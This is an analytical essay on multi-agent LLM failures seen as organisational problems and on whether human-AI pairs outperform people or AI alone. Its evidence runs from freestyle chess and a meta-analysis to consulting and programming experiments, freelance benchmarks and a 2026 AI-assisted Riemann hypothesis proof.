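Gardner and Baulin call the agency of LLM systems a facade and think both sides of this dispute rely on the wrong concept. A language model transforms large arrays of numbers, and in their view, words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing precise to that description. They worry that researchers will try to engineer vague mental states instead of improving the mathematics. They also point out that some broad formal definitions of an agent include thermostats and soap bubbles. They would put more effort into models of the world and into systems whose intelligence does not belong to any one bounded individual.

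This is reasonable advice for some researchers, but Ana still has to predict what her assistant will do, and Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 defence of talk about goals still holds for that purpose. An institution that has to set permissions or assign blame also needs to identify a unit that acts, even if that unit consists of a model, its harness and the company that runs them.

### Failures as problems of organising

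Failures in teams of LLM agents offer some evidence about which older ideas matter most. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues that examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. In one breakdown, about 42 per cent of the failures came from system specification and design, such as ambiguous roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37 per cent came from misalignment between agents, such as one failing to pass on information. The rest, about a fifth, involved poor checking or stopping at the wrong time.

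La Malfa and colleagues cite the 37 per cent as evidence that language models lack social skills. The larger share points to mistakes by the people who designed the teams. Better social skills would not fix a team in which nobody had decided who could declare the job finished. A MOISE+ specification might have exposed that gap before the agents started.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, goes further and reports that the failures in an existing taxonomy could be sorted "almost perfectly" into the universal problems of organising. The taxonomy was based on 1,642 execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did. The universal problems are those that any group with a goal has to solve, whether its members are people or programs. One well-known list in organisation theory has four: dividing the work into tasks,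 allocating the tasks, rewarding people for doing them, and giving them the information they need.

The blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations* describes such failures. In one, an agent guesses at missing information when it should ask. In another, a reviewer confirms that code compiles but never checks whether it does what the user wanted. The first is an information problem on the list of four. The second could be a problem of dividing the work, if nobody was assigned to check the whole program, or of information, if the reviewer never saw the original request.

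That ambiguity is a reason for caution about the near-perfect fit. Categories broad enough to cover every organisation will fit most failures, and the result would be more striking if many failures could have fallen outside them. The result still supports the view that designers of agent teams should read organisation theory as well as computer science.

The INSEAD paper does not claim that human remedies will carry over to AI agents, and says that workable solutions remain to be discovered. Remedies that do carry over may not all work equally well. In the sepsis experiment, naming a safety lead helped teams much more than a group chat did, though both are ordinary remedies in a human office.

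## Whether hybrids outperform people or AI alone

Adding a person to a team of agents is another organisational remedy, usually recommended because people expect better results. Better results can mean augmentation, where the person and the AI together outperform the person alone, or complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, where they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 70 per cent of scans correctly alone, a program reads 80 per cent correctly, and the radiologist reads 76 per cent correctly with the program's help. This is augmentation but not complementarity, because the program alone would have read more scans correctly.

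When a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision, any difference between the pair and the AI comes from the person's overrides:

accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the AI + wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

For every 100 scans, the radiologist changed four more of the program's readings from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A study that compared only radiologists with and without the program would show a gain of six points but not this loss. Augmentation is still the right standard where the law or safety requires a person to decide, because the program cannot be used alone in those cases.

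### The chess record

Chess provided the first popular evidence for complementarity. In June 2005 the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could combine people and computers. Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and specialised chess hardware, were among the favourites, but neither reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). One computer playing without human help did reach the quarter-finals, where a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

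ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winning team, ZackS, as two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who had used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1685 could expect to score about one point in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

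Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at getting their computers to look deeply into positions. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes his conclusion that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch later found some support for this in centaur chess, where AI replaced traditional chess skills and made different human skills useful.

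The tournament was not an experiment, though. Teams chose their own equipment, and nobody tested the winners' three computers on their own. Some of the winners' advantage may have come from having three computers, or from comparing different programs' suggestions, which software can also do.

Centaurs did not keep their advantage in chess. In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, a computer engine finished first and the best centaur came third. That year, Kasparov still thought that a centaur with a suitable operator could beat the top computers, though he had no such hopes for unaided humans. Collins quotes him in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* describing a few years of real competition between people and machines, after which machines will be better at chess for the rest of history. The chess record therefore suggests that real complementarity can disappear as the machine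 improves.

### A hundred experiments

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched more than 5,000 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons.

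Results from tasks scored on different scales are hard to combine, so the analysis used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
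| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, when creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the experiments found augmentation but not complementarity. Results varied a lot, and the most important factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. One experiment used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent.

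By the formula above, people's overrides lowered accuracy by a net four points on reviews and raised it by 17 on birds, compared with the AI alone. There was room for improvement on both tasks, because if people and the AI make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right about 88 per cent of the time on the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95 per cent of the time on the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). The bird-watchers got most of the available benefit, while the review-readers would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI answer.

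Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the figures, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly. People can misjudge when to trust the AI by relying on it too much, which includes automation bias, or by ignoring it when it is right. Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answers, made no significant difference on average.

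In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence is therefore mostly about AI as an adviser. Little of it covers partnerships in which a person and an AI rework a plan together, or a supervisor with a team of agents.

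The tasks were also narrower than most jobs. About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved choosing between fixed options, and only 34 comparisons involved creating something. The meta-analysis left out any task that a person or an AI could not attempt alone, which excludes some of the most promising uses of a partnership. Nearly all the experiments predate LLM agents. If the pattern holds, as AI improves, more tasks will move from the fifth row of the table to the last, where giving a human the final say lowers accuracy.

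### Consultants and programmers

The best-known experiment on professional work appeared in the 2023 working paper that introduced "centaur" and "cyborg" consultants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it.

Some of the consultants did 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12 per cent more tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced answers that graders rated about 40 per cent higher. The other consultants, also with or without GPT-4, advised a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interviews. The researchers designed this problem so that the spreadsheet was misleading without the interviews, and GPT-4 tended to miss this. About 84 per cent of consultants without AI got the right answer,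 compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

The consultants did much better with GPT-4 than without it on the shoe tasks, which is augmentation, but worse with it on the investment problem. Neither result shows complementarity, because the main comparisons did not include GPT-4 working alone. On the shoe tasks, GPT-4's first answer might have scored as well as the consultants' edited versions.

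The AI in that study was a chatbot. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, tested a tool closer to an agent. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed it had saved them about 20 per cent of their time. The study was small, and its estimate is out of date because it used early-2025 models, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is a good reason to be sceptical of users' own reports.

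METR then tried to repeat the study with newer tools. The results pointed towards a speed-up, but many programmers kept jobs out of the study that they did not want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the biggest gains. This reluctance is also making it harder to measure the human-only baseline that any test of augmentation needs.

Harang Ju and Sinan Aral ran a larger experiment in 2025, in which more than 2,000 people made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. People with an agent produced more per person and wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images. The experiment compared two kinds of partner, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have done as well alone.

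### One round of feedback on freelance jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the freelance marketplace Upwork, measured how much a person's feedback improves an agent. It used 322 fairly simple jobs that clients had paid for, in fields from engineering to translation. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, such as a word count or the columns required in a spreadsheet. An agent completed a job only if it met every criterion marked critical or important. When it failed, a freelancer could explain what was wrong, and the agent tried again.

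| Model | Jobs completed at first attempt | Jobs completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

After feedback, the agents succeeded on 18 to 23 per cent of the failed jobs they retried, depending on the model. Yi and colleagues did not test retries without feedback, so some of the gain may come from having a second chance. The feedback also covered the criteria the second attempt had to meet, and few real clients would be so precise about what they want.

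Yi and colleagues also work out when feedback is worth its cost. If a job is worth V, a method that succeeds with probability s and costs c has an expected value of sV − c. The more expensive of two methods is therefore worthwhile when the job is worth more than

V* = (difference in cost) / (difference in success rate)

If a round of feedback costs an extra $10 and raises Claude's success rate from 39.8 to 51.2 per cent, it pays for itself on jobs worth more than about $88. But if a second attempt without feedback would have cost almost nothing and reached 48 per cent, feedback would add only 3.2 points and pay for itself only on jobs worth more than about $310. The missing comparison with a second attempt without feedback could therefore change a manager's decision on most small jobs.

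In the paper's illustration of this model, an agent alone is best for low-value jobs, an agent with feedback for more valuable ones, and a person alone for the most valuable. The last result implies that a person alone succeeds more often than an agent with feedback. On these jobs, then, Yi and colleagues' case for collaboration depends on saving money and does not require complementarity in the quality of the work.

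The agents in UpBench had no web access and only simple tools, and all three models are now old. The gain from feedback could be quite different for current agents, which fail less often but may fail in ways that reviewers find harder to detect.

### Testing pairs or agents alone

In their 2025 position paper *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson argue that researchers should routinely use "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Developers tend to improve whatever the standard tests measure, and most of those tests have an AI work alone, which rewards replacing people over helping them. Centaur evaluations can also measure directly whether an AI is helpful and whether its users can understand its output, and they can include harder and more realistic tasks than an AI could manage alone.

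The Remote Labor Index, a prominent test of the kind they want to supplement, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

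Agents' scores on the index rose sixteenfold in 13 months, which weakens one practical argument for centaur evaluations, that agents alone cannot do enough real work for a solo test to be informative. But the index gives no credit for failed work, even if a freelancer could fix it in ten minutes. Two agents that both score 41.3 per cent could therefore differ greatly in how useful their failed work is, and a client who employs both people and agents needs to know this.

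The professionals' work was still better on more than half of the projects. If the pattern in the meta-analysis applies, a human-AI pair has the best chance of beating both partners on these projects. A centaur evaluation could test this, but its score would depend on who takes part and how much practice they have had, and recruiting people is expensive and slow. The AI systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' review were already old when it was published.

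The most useful study design would give the same tasks to people working alone, agents working alone and human-agent pairs, and record the cost of each. It should also allow agents working alone as many attempts as the pairs.

### Open and closed domains

In *Beyond Human and Machine*, Pareschi argues that centaurs suit open domains, while closed domains often favour replacing the human altogether. He takes the distinction from physics, where open systems exchange matter and energy with their surroundings and closed systems exchange only energy. He also draws on the work of Carl Hewitt, who treated organisations as open systems that constantly exchange information with the outside world.

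Chess is his example of a closed domain, because everything relevant to choosing a move is on the board or in the rules. A strong enough engine therefore needs no outside information, and once engines reached that point, human advice added complexity without improving play. Art is his example of an open domain. An artist draws on events, other people's work and personal experience, and the finished work changes the world that the next artist responds to. A generator can supply variations, but the artist supplies the concept and interprets the results.

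The result of the 2005 tournament is hard to explain by closure alone. Chess was just as closed then, but engines were weaker, and people with computers still beat computers alone. Closure may explain why a machine was likely to overtake people eventually, since an engine can play millions of games against itself and always find out who won. It can't be used to predict when that will happen, and a designer who followed the rule in 2005 would have removed the human too early.

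The meta-analysis modestly supports the other half of the claim. Human-AI pairs did better on creative tasks than on choices between fixed options, and the difference was statistically significant, though the gain on creative tasks was not clearly above zero. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to being able to divide the work, rather than to the tasks being open-ended. Making a picture or writing a report takes an idea, which people may be better at, and a lot of routine detail, which AI may do as well or better. If this explanation is right, the advantage will shrink if AI becomes better at the ideas too.

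### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder case for Pareschi's distinction. Checking a proof is about as closed as a task can be, since the axioms are fixed and Lean can check the proof mechanically. But finding a proof can draw on ideas from any branch of the subject, and which theorems are worth proving depends on what mathematicians care about.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check of all 175,187 files the next day. The files depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written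 checker also accepted the proof.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge began with two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then began to take the lead. An older argument for a related problem relies on how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. As a substitute, they were considering a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He counted tens of such moments and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

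The case for augmentation, where a hybrid outperforms people alone, is very strong, since mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years. Complementarity, where the hybrid also outperforms AI alone, is harder to establish. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process. Alpöge's choice of direction clearly mattered, but one success with his guidance doesn't show that the guidance was necessary. Testing that would require the same model to attempt the problem without him, with similar computing power.

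The human baseline is uncertain too. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has been working on a separate proof without AI. His manuscript is more than 900 pages long, and he says it still has problems and is far from ready. If it succeeds, the partnership will have been faster than a person alone, but not the only way to reach the result.

The Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, allows a rough comparison between AI alone and a human-AI partnership. OpenAI's agents solved a version of it in 88 hours in September 2026, although Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, stresses the human research that came before. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, announced a stronger result two months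 later. The comparison seems to favor the partnership but is unfair, because the pair had been working on the problem before OpenAI's announcement and had two more months after it.

The distinction between open and closed fits Alpöge's account better when applied to parts of a job instead of whole domains. His main contribution came early, when the task was to find a promising approach. Claude did better than he did once there was a definite argument to complete and a checker that could reject mistakes. This is close to the division of labour that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, in which AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. However, an AI that learns to choose promising directions would take over Alpöge's part as well, even though that part is open.

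Understanding the proof is still at least partly a job for people. Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough to say yet whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians hoped for. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so readers must still rely on the Lean version for those. An AI could finish the guide, but mathematicians would still have to read it to find out whether it explains the proof to them.
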